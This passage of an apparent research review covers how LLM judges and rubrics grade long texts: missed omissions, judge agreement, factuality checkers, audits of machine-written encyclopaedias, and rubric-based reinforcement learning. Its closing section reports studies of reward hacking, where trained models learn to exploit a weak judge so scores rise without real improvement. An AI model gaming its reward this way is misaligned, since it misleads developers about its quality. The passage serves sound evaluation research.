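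Other judges have also had weak results. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) tested three automatic judges, two of them with about 8 billion parameters, on legal answers from JudgmentBench. The judges' rankings of the answers had a correlation of at most 0.068 with the lawyers' rankings. This is partly a problem with the test, since the lawyers' own rubric scores barely separated good answers from weaker ones.

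Comparisons of judges on GAMUT and on the company security reports suggest that stronger judges are much more consistent with each other. Judges can agree and still share the same mistakes, but they would be unlikely to agree this much if their verdicts were close to random. The reversal test is a good reason to distrust small judges, and it is worth repeating with a current one.

### Noticing what is missing

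Judges find it much harder to notice an omission if no criterion names the missing fact. A judge grading a biography against "mentions the herbarium" only has to look for the herbarium, but to apply "leaves out nothing important" it must first work out what the biography should have contained, with no reminder in the text.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to identify missing text even when they have the complete original. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code, gave 14 models both versions, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2 percent, and GPT-4o had 42.0 percent. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

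Added lines were much easier to find. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in the poems and scored at least 86 percent on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate one part of a text to another. A deleted line, unlike an added one, leaves the model nothing to attend to. They tested this explanation by putting a marker wherever a line was missing, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3 percent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 percent. The result supports the explanation, although a marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

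In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still covered only the original 14 models, so it doesn't show whether later models do better. Related tests from 2026 suggest that models still have trouble noticing omissions, though less than before. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys with either two wrong items added or two correct items deleted. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71 percent of the added items but restored only 10 percent of the deleted ones. The 72-billion-parameter version caught 86 percent and restored 38 percent, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already correct. A frontier model still did worse on deletions than on additions.

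In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to grading long texts. A judge checked a clinical note for problems against a transcript of the consultation. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean version and one that either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. They tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model without extended reasoning. The judges ranked the clean note above one with added or altered content 79 to 94 percent of the time, but above one with an omission only 50 to 63 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

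In practice a judge is given only one note, and the best design that gave scores could hardly distinguish a note with an omission from a complete one. Rewording the prompt and running the judge eight times didn't solve this. Two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
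|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole note (best design) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

About a third of the improvement came from having a list of specific facts and the rest from giving a separate verdict on each. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the single-call method could also reason at length before answering and the whole-note judges could not. A Gemini judge did better than the GPT model without a list, flagging about 20 percent of notes with omissions and no more than 4 percent of complete ones.

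Both list-based methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. Such a fact would often still satisfy a checklist, so these failures matter less for grading against required facts than for medical records.

A strong argument for giving the judge a list of required facts is that each criterion then specifies something the judge can look for. A general criterion such as "covers everything important" can be unreliable even with a strong judge because it doesn't specify what to look for.

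### Clinicians and models on completeness

A checklist helps only if it contains the right facts. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models and clinicians agree on which medical answers are incomplete. They used three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) with three types of rubric: a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a question-specific checklist.

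The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. A judge that guessed at random would score 0.5. On MedExpert, a collection of 540 answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. The checklists scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than the simple scales, probably because a model had written the checklists.

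On HealthBench, AUC with the simple scales ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. This result is harder to interpret because DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as complete only if GPT-4.1 decided that it met at least 75 percent of the physicians' positive criteria. HealthBench's "ideal" answers failed this test 77 percent of the time, and a judge could reasonably accept many of those that failed. When the judges used the physicians' criteria instead, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude these figures because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to decide which answers were complete. The figures show that models given the same criteria reach similar verdicts, but they don't show that clinicians would agree with those verdicts.

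The judges were not useful for sorting answers either, since clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all the answers to catch 90 percent of the incomplete ones.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6 percent of the time. In 30.2 percent of cases their reasons were entirely different. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A revision based on the judge's criticism would have left out the warning the clinician wanted.

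GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, decided whether the reasons matched, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. A high rate of matching verdicts doesn't show that a judge found what the expert found, so an evaluator who wants to use the verdicts to improve a text also needs to compare the reasons.

### Clearer wording and agreement among judges

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the effect of clarifying criteria on which judges disagree. In October 2026, they used three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judges. They split each rubric into small clauses, found the ones on which the five judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way. They did not use human ratings to choose or edit the clauses.

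The table shows results for SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts rated. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kendall's tau measures agreement with the experts.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
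| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other but did not detectably improve their agreement with experts. The differences in the last column are too small to show that either rewrite helped or hurt. On HealthBench and a set of rated conversations, rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. For HealthBench, this may be because Han and Kim rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15 percent of the cases.

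A likely explanation is that the model chose one meaning for an ambiguous clause without knowing which one the experts intended. "Covers her scientific work" could require a biography of Halvorsen to name the moss genus or to explain why the genus mattered. If the rewritten version requires only the name, all five judges may agree even though the experts wanted the explanation. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

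A judge can understand the text and still give the wrong verdict. Under one HealthBench criterion, a reply fails if it asks the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then marked the criterion as "met". GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Criteria that forbid something are easy to misapply in this way, so an evaluator should test them on a few obvious examples first.

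### Self-preference and order effects

Grading texts one at a time prevents a judge from favouring the first of two, but the judge may still favour text it wrote itself (self-preference). Zheng and colleagues documented both effects in 2023, although DeLucia and colleagues note that GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time in the same work.

A specific criterion probably leaves less room for self-preference. A judge has much less freedom in deciding whether a biography gives 1943 as the year of death than in deciding whether it is engaging. On GAMUT, whose criteria are mostly specific, only the weaker Qwen judge showed signs of favouring itself.

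Using several judges from one company may not help much. On all three datasets in Han and Kim's study, the three Claude judges agreed with each other more than three small judges from different companies did. The Claude models also differed in size from the other group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the company. Still, it is a reason not to treat three related models as independent judges.

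The order of material within a prompt can also affect scores. When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions from before the poems to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 fell from 78.8 to 66.1 percent and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 48.7 to 36.6 percent. The same change had little effect on scores for computer code. Evaluators who compare two judges should therefore use the same prompt layout for both.

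### Remedies with measured gains

In Pan and colleagues' tests, judges were more accurate when they checked each criterion in a separate call and when they explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. The tests measured balanced accuracy on a sample of the easy and hard sets.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| All criteria in one call, reasoning first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
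| One criterion per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion per call, reasoning first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The two changes also made judges agree more closely. On one set of responses, scores from three judges ranged from 55 to 80 percent with the first method and from 62 to 74 percent with the last.

The benefit of separate calls is probably smaller than the table shows, because the test included only cases that models had disagreed about when checking all the criteria at once, and the correct answers came largely from models checking one criterion at a time. Separate calls are also expensive, since a rubric with 26 criteria needs 26 calls for every text.

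Having a judge reason before its verdict doesn't guarantee a better result. HealthBench's official grading prompt requires an explanation first, yet Han and Kim's judges agreed less with physicians when they used it (macro-F1 of 0.62) than when they used a score-only prompt (0.68). The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause.

An evaluator can also require evidence for each verdict. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics lists this and reducing bias as the two main ways to make judges more reliable. If a judge has to quote the sentence that gives the year of death, for example, a program can confirm that the sentence exists and a person can check it in seconds. A quotation can't prove that a fact is missing, but the judge can name the missing fact, as Fox and colleagues' method of checking facts separately does. A physician on their team looked at ten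 notes where the method disagreed with the best whole-note judge, and sided with the method on all ten.

Using several judges helps most when they all agree. Pan and colleagues tested four models as judges on 506 human-labelled cases. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6 percent of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5 percent of the time and the best single judge 79.9 percent. Two further models then read the judges' reasons, and accuracy rose to 85.4 percent on the cases where these two reached the same verdict. It therefore makes more sense to accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person than to let the majority decide.

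## Invented details and claims that no source can settle

Suppose a model's biography of Ines Halvorsen falsely adds that she won a gold medal in Stockholm in 1911. None of the eight required facts is about a medal, so the biography's recall stays at 0.625. The model could invent ten more prizes without lowering it. Even GAMUT, which penalizes contradictions, does not penalize invented items outside its lists.

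Biographies and encyclopaedia articles are especially prone to invented details because they consist largely of names, dates and places, which are easy to make up. Jafari and colleagues found that claims contradicting the evidence were consistently most common in biographies, although unsupported claims were even more common.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a score that can miss invented details. The model wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists, and the researchers collected known facts about each person. They paired each biography with every collected fact about its subject and calculated the share of pairs that were consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the pairs, with the majority of five verdicts deciding each one. Earlier research had found that this method agreed with people more than 95 percent of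 the time. But an invented medal would lower the score only if it conflicted with one of the collected facts.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate such scores cheaply. They combined a few hundred of these expensive verdicts with many from a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and got more precise estimates than the alternative methods did at every budget they tried. With cheaper verdicts, an evaluator can check more facts but still won't find errors outside the list.

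### Penalties and separate checks

A rubric's author can add criteria that subtract points, as HealthBench does with its 8-point penalty for inventing clinical information. A specific penalty, such as one for claiming that Halvorsen won a medal, works only if the author expects that error. A general penalty for "invented details" covers any invention, but the judge needs a source to compare the text with. If it has only the list of required facts, it must rely on its own memory, which is probably least reliable for obscure people. A yes-or-no penalty also subtracts the same number of points for one invented prize as for ten.

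The other common fix is to check every claim separately and report precision alongside recall. This should catch the medal if the source is good enough, but the result depends heavily on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two automatic checkers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. One found no support for 28.8 percent of the claims, the other found none for 11.0 percent, and 8.7 percent were unsupported according to both. Both found more unsupported claims in answers about finance than in any other subject, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates.

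True but irrelevant statements can also raise a text's precision score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that gave long answers.

Checking every claim is expensive, so some evaluators check only a sample. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) tests how well this works as texts get longer. The auditor picks claims at random and passes the text if the evidence supports all of them. If a text has n claims, one of them false, and the auditor checks b claims, then:

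P(the false claim escapes) = 1 − b ÷ n

If a text makes ten claims and one is false, a grader who checks five at random will miss the false one half the time. If the writer adds 70 true claims, a grader who checks five will miss it 94 percent of the time. Suppose half of all texts contain one false claim and the rest contain none. Passing this check then raises the probability that a text is fully accurate from 50 to 67 percent if it makes ten claims, but only to 52 percent if it makes 80.

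### Why a claim can lack support

Even a full check leaves the evaluator to decide what a missing source means. A claim can lack support for four reasons:

- **It is false.** The archive gives 1943 as the year of Halvorsen's death, and the biography says 1934.
- **This source doesn't mention it.** An encyclopaedia entry on Halvorsen might leave out the name of the expedition's ship, which the archive records.
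- **No source that the evaluator found mentions it.** Halvorsen may have hummed while pressing flowers, but nobody seems to have written it down.
- **It isn't a factual claim.** No source could show that her life is an inspiration to us all.

FActScore's "not-supported" label combines the first three, and opinions can end up there too.

A better source can settle some of these claims. *LLMPEDIA* includes an article that GPT-5 mini wrote from memory about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims that the researchers checked and could not settle the other six. A selection of other websites supported five of those six.

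Other claims may stay unsettled because nobody recorded the event. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a machine-written autobiography with the records of the life it describes. Of the 366 days the book covered, 354 (97 percent) failed verification, but the records contradicted only 19 (5 percent). The study calls only those 19 days "fabricated", because an unrecorded scene may still have happened.

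### How VeriScore leaves out uncheckable statements

VeriScore is meant to remove the fourth kind of claim before checking begins. A language model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace a pronoun such as "she" with the person's name. The model extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, along with any time, place or other detail needed to identify it.

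In tests by Song and colleagues, VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and almost none from short stories. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, which included statements such as "3.2 is a number", and preferred VeriScore's 93 percent of the time.

VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives a judge up to ten results. To find out what such results can settle, Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims:

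| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The results support the claim | 55% |
| The results contradict it | 2.8% |
| The results leave part of it unsettled | 40% |
| Some results support part of it and others contradict that part | 2.2% |

Some claims were too vague to look up, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review". For others, the search results covered each part of the claim but not the connection between the parts. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no search result connected stuffed tigers with that period. A historian might be able to settle the question, so "unsettled" often means only that a quick search was not enough.

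Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues combined the last three rows into a single "unsupported" category. VeriScore therefore avoids penalizing opinions, but it treats a false date the same as one that the evidence doesn't settle.

Its final score is F1@K, with K set to the median number of claims that models make on each type of task. Among 16 models tested in 2024, GPT-4o had the highest average, at 66.5 percent. It scored 86.7 percent on LongFact but 56.7 percent on biographies. Researchers still use the method with newer judges. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5.

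### How FactBench labels undecidable claims

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts unsettled claims in a separate category. Its checker, VERIFY, splits an answer into units and labels each one by type, such as fact, claim, instruction, question or disclaimer. "Facts" are objective statements, while "claims" may depend on context, such as a statement that the difference between two products is "relatively small". VERIFY checks only facts and claims. It rewrites each one and searches the web for it, much as SAFE does, then labels it supported, unsupported or undecidable. It uses "unsupported" only if it finds convincing evidence against the statement.

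An undecidable statement counts half as much as an unsupported one in the hallucination score:

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) ÷ √(all checkable statements)

The Halvorsen biography has two contradicted claims and three unverifiable ones among its 20, so H = (2 + 1.5) ÷ √20 = 0.78. Without the three unverifiable claims (the pony, the coffee and the humming), H would be 2 ÷ √17 = 0.49. The square root makes errors in long texts count for more than they would in a simple average, so a text twice as long with the same share of errors has a score about 1.4 times as high.

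Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used this score to find 1,000 real user requests that tended to produce false or undecidable statements. They sorted these by the strength of the models that had originally answered them, with the strongest models' failures in the "hard" group. They then measured the share of statements that VERIFY marked as supported in new answers:

| Model | Hard requests | Easy requests |
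|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.6% | 86.6% |

The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one because it had the most undecidable statements of all four models, even though a lower proportion of its statements were unsupported. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trace the undecidable statements mainly to its frequent use of adjectives such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". A two-way label would have made the larger model look less truthful, even though much of the difference was in its style.

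The choice of checker affected measured precision more than the choice of model. For GPT-4o's answers to the hard requests, precision was 57 percent with FActScore, 67 percent with SAFE and 87 percent with Factcheck-GPT, which relies on the judge model's internal knowledge when it finds no evidence. The methods also split answers into claims differently, so claims that no source can settle don't explain the whole gap.

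VERIFY's scores for whole answers correlated better with human judgements than the other methods' scores did. But the comparison doesn't show whether VERIFY distinguishes false statements from undecidable ones, because the human annotators labelled both as "other". Their only other label was "factual".

The effect of a third label also depends on how much text it covers. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks research reports, labels whole sentences as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. A sentence is inconclusive if any part of it is. "Halvorsen, who disliked coffee, taught in Copenhagen" would be inconclusive even though the archive confirms her job.

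### What each rule rewards

An evaluator who wants a single precision score has to either count unverifiable claims as failures or leave them out. For the Halvorsen biography, counting the three unverifiable claims as failures gives the earlier precision of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and leaving them out gives 15 ÷ 17 = 0.88.

The difference matters more once a writer, or a model in training, adapts to the rule. The table shows how each change the model might make to the biography affects both scores.

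| Version of the biography | Supported, contradicted, unverifiable | Count as failures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Removes the three unverifiable details | 15, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Replaces them with vague statements that the archive supports | 18, 2, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adds 20 more unverifiable details | 15, 2, 23 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Replaces the wrong year of death with an unverifiable last illness | 15, 1, 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

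Counting unverifiable claims as failures encourages vagueness. The model scores higher if it removes the claim that Halvorsen kept a pony, even if she did keep one, and slightly higher still if it writes that she "was interested in plants". A biographer who had interviewed Halvorsen's niece would lose points for every new fact from the interview.

Leaving unverifiable claims out of the score encourages the model to add unfounded details. It can add any number of hobbies and conversations without lowering its score, as long as no source contradicts them. It can even raise its score by replacing a checkable error with a claim nobody can check. This seems the more dangerous incentive for biographies, because small personal details make a text more convincing and are often the hardest to verify.

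FactBench gives unverifiable claims half weight, which reduces both incentives but removes neither. Reporting all three shares, here 75 percent supported, 10 percent contradicted and 15 percent unverifiable, is more informative because readers can then apply either rule. The evaluator could also require a source for every claim that ought to have one, such as claims about prizes or degrees, and be more tolerant of harmless description.

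### Audits of machine-written encyclopaedias

The gap between the two rules is much larger in *LLMPEDIA*, the most detailed audit of machine-written encyclopaedia articles. The study used GPT-5 mini to write roughly a million articles, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and moving on to the subjects that each article linked to. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 had a matching Wikipedia page.

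A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the evidence. The researchers searched for this evidence using only the subject's name, so a false statement in the article could not influence the search. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, they used up to three pages from a list of 133 trusted websites.

They also compared GPT-5 mini's articles with Grokipedia's on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's model Grok writes the articles and chooses their citations, and readers can only suggest corrections.

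| Articles | Supported | False | Unverifiable | Precision without unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, random subjects on Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, subjects not on Wikipedia | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, heavily edited subjects | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 98.6% |
| Grokipedia, heavily edited subjects | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 97.3% |

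The second row uses the trusted websites as evidence, and the others use Wikipedia. In the first row, GPT-5 mini is right either about two thirds of the time or nearly always, depending on the rule. The second row has the lowest share of supported claims but nearly the highest precision once the evaluator drops unverifiable claims.

*LLMPEDIA* attributes this to a shortage of evidence rather than a rise in falsehoods, and suggests that the model knows more than the sources can confirm. That may be partly true, but the data can't establish it, because an invented detail about an obscure village is unlikely to contradict the little that the few available pages say. In the random sample, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68 percent, if every unverifiable claim were false, to about 99 percent, if every one were true.

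The 1.2 percent false rate is also less certain than it looks. One person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other websites, and agreed with about 88 to 94 percent of its "supported" and "unverifiable" labels. Errors of this size barely affect a figure like 68.4 percent, but they could hide many false claims. If one in 30 "supported" claims were false, the false rate would rise by more than two percentage points.

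The audit also leaves out some of the worst cases. Of the 433 sampled subjects with no Wikipedia page, 122 had no usable evidence on the trusted websites either, so the table omits them. The researchers warn that some of the encyclopaedia's subjects may not exist at all. An article about an invented person would probably be left out of the results because there would be no evidence to check it against.

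Grokipedia's false rate was about twice GPT-5 mini's, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Grokipedia's articles averaged about 7,400 words and GPT-5 mini's 2,000, and longer articles are more likely to include details that Wikipedia leaves out. Checking ten claims also covers a much smaller share of a long article. The people who ran the audit had built one of the two encyclopaedias. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles in its sample were largely adapted from Wikipedia, which should make them easier to verify there.

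Wiki Education, which runs Wikipedia training programmes, found a related problem by checking articles against their sources. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that an AI detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles. About half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking the flagged articles. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that each contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. Wiki Education points out that such a failure doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

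The two-thirds figure is a share of articles, so it can't be compared with *LLMPEDIA*'s rates for claims. It also covers only articles that the detector flagged, and articles by people can fail in the same way. But it shows why checking that a citation exists and fits the subject isn't enough. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes similar errors in translated articles, including swapped sources and paragraphs that cite unrelated material.

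### People without a Wikipedia page

A test that draws its subjects from Wikipedia misses many of the people and things that users ask about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots and found that 52 percent, including minor companies, software tools and living people, had no Wikipedia page. The researchers gathered up to ten web pages on each name, asked 15 models for a paragraph about it, and checked the claims with FActScore's method.

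Eight of the models were tested on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight were less accurate on subjects without one, including two models that could search the web. People were one of the hardest categories. Web pages supported 88 percent of GPT-4o's claims about people and 95 percent of its claims about culture and entertainment. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 80 and 93 percent.

Averages like these don't show how often a description contains at least one unsupported claim. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models described, the sources supported 95.1 percent of GPT-4o's claims, but only 39.7 percent of its descriptions had support for every claim. These models are now old, but even with better models, a low rate of unsupported claims can leave many long texts with at least one.

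The true results are probably worse for the most obscure subjects, because Zhao and colleagues removed any name for which they found no usable web page. But their checker was sometimes too strict. They manually reviewed the claims it had marked as unsupported for 50 subjects and found that 19 to 27 percent, depending on the model, were not mistakes. The checker had either missed the right passage or misread it.

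Sources can also be wrong or out of date. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims by two models that search the web, and attributed 18 percent to contradictory information online. One page described the computer scientist Dongmei Zhang as an assistant managing director at Microsoft Research Asia, while another called her a deputy managing director. Both pages could have been correct when they were written. A checker that finds only the older page will reject the current title, and a rubric based on that page will require the outdated one.

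Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording the date of each source and marking facts that are likely to change, such as a person's job. They also need to decide which sources to trust. *What did Elon change?* found 42 Grokipedia citations to the Nazi website Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy website InfoWars. If an evaluator checks only whether the cited page supports a claim, any claim that accurately repeats one of these sites will pass.

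### One life made from two people

A biography as a whole can be false even if a reliable source supports every claim in it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley. A model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure with the same name. FActScore checks each claim for support separately, so this biography scored 100 percent.

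A list of required facts doesn't solve the problem, because the biography can state every fact on a list about the swimmer and then add the other man's death, which no criterion mentions.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. It splits the text into claims.
2. It groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
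4. It checks every claim in the group against only that page.

A text that clearly describes two people called Dick Hanley has two groups of claims and loses no points, but if it presents them as one man, the claims about one of them fail. In another example, a biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him the education of two other men with the same name, including a physics degree. It scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore.

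To see how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave models five Wikipedia passages per name, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies by each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
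| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which helped its individual claims count as supported, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found.

The names were ambiguous by design, so these gaps would be smaller for ordinary biographies. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but gave Llama 86.4 percent, eight points more than the human annotators, so it missed many of the mergers.

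The method is also harder to use outside Wikipedia, which has a separate page for each person. On the open web, the evaluator first has to work out whether a professional profile and a list of publications belong to the same person. *LLMPEDIA* has this problem even with place names. If two of its articles link to different towns simply as "Dresden", its software treats them as one subject, and the second town never gets its own article.

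## Whether the score holds up when models are trained on it

Developers also use rubrics to train models, and a rubric's mistakes matter more there than in testing. If a rubric wrongly gives a point for a vague sentence, the mistake may hardly affect a comparison of finished models. But during training the model writes many thousands of answers, and whatever earns points becomes more common, so the model can learn to include the vague sentence every time. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model's score rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure.

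### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A judge, GPT-4o mini, grades each answer using a rubric for that question. The grade is the answer's reward.
3. The training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely in future and those with below-average rewards less likely.

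The third step uses a method called GRPO, which calculates how much better each answer is than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four biographies of Ines Halvorsen that state four, five, five and six of the eight required facts. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.75, so their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last biography more likely and the first less likely, although the model never sees the list of facts.

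### Evidence that rubrics help in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using rubrics that OpenAI models wrote from reference answers. They compared this with training on a judge's direct score from 1 to 10. The best rubric method did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench and 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 percent would count as a 31 percent gain. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more independent, because that test doesn't use a rubric. In the best method, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score instead of separate verdicts to be added up.

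In another experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

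Giving the judge only a reference answer produced about two thirds of the largest gain, so expert information in any form seems to account for much of the benefit.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a different method. A large model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The smaller model being trained wrote two answers to each instruction, and a judge scored them against the checklist, with help from code where possible. Training then favoured the higher-scoring answer, using only the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one criterion.

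"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models" reports that training on checklist scores was the only method in the study that improved the model on all five tests, with gains of 6 points on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The title is a little too strong, because a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single learned score, produced a much larger gain on AlpacaEval. There was also an early sign of reward hacking, as some responses gave an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct response without excessive or off-topic information.

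### When the training score and other measures diverge

A rising training score shows only that the model is getting better at satisfying one judge with one set of rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers were improving too. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions that were not in the training data.

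Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, eventually to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600. Greater strictness would explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose. A second study found the same pattern with different judges, which makes it less likely that the stronger judge had just become less accurate as the answers changed.

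*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training with GPT-4o mini as the judge and training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these judgments that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with GPT-4o mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with gpt-oss-120b.

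The model trained with the stronger judge also scored higher on HealthBench, where a different judge graded answers using physicians' rubrics. Its score rose to 31.9 percent and finished at 31.6, while the score of the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 29.3 and fell to 27.7. A better training judge is therefore one of the best-supported remedies, at least for small models answering medical and science questions. It is also expensive, because the judge must grade every answer in a training run, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o mini.

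Researchers usually can't tell exactly when a model begins to exploit a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made this easier to study by deliberately giving a judge known biases, so that the researchers could see when the model started to exploit them.

### Longer answers that meet more criteria

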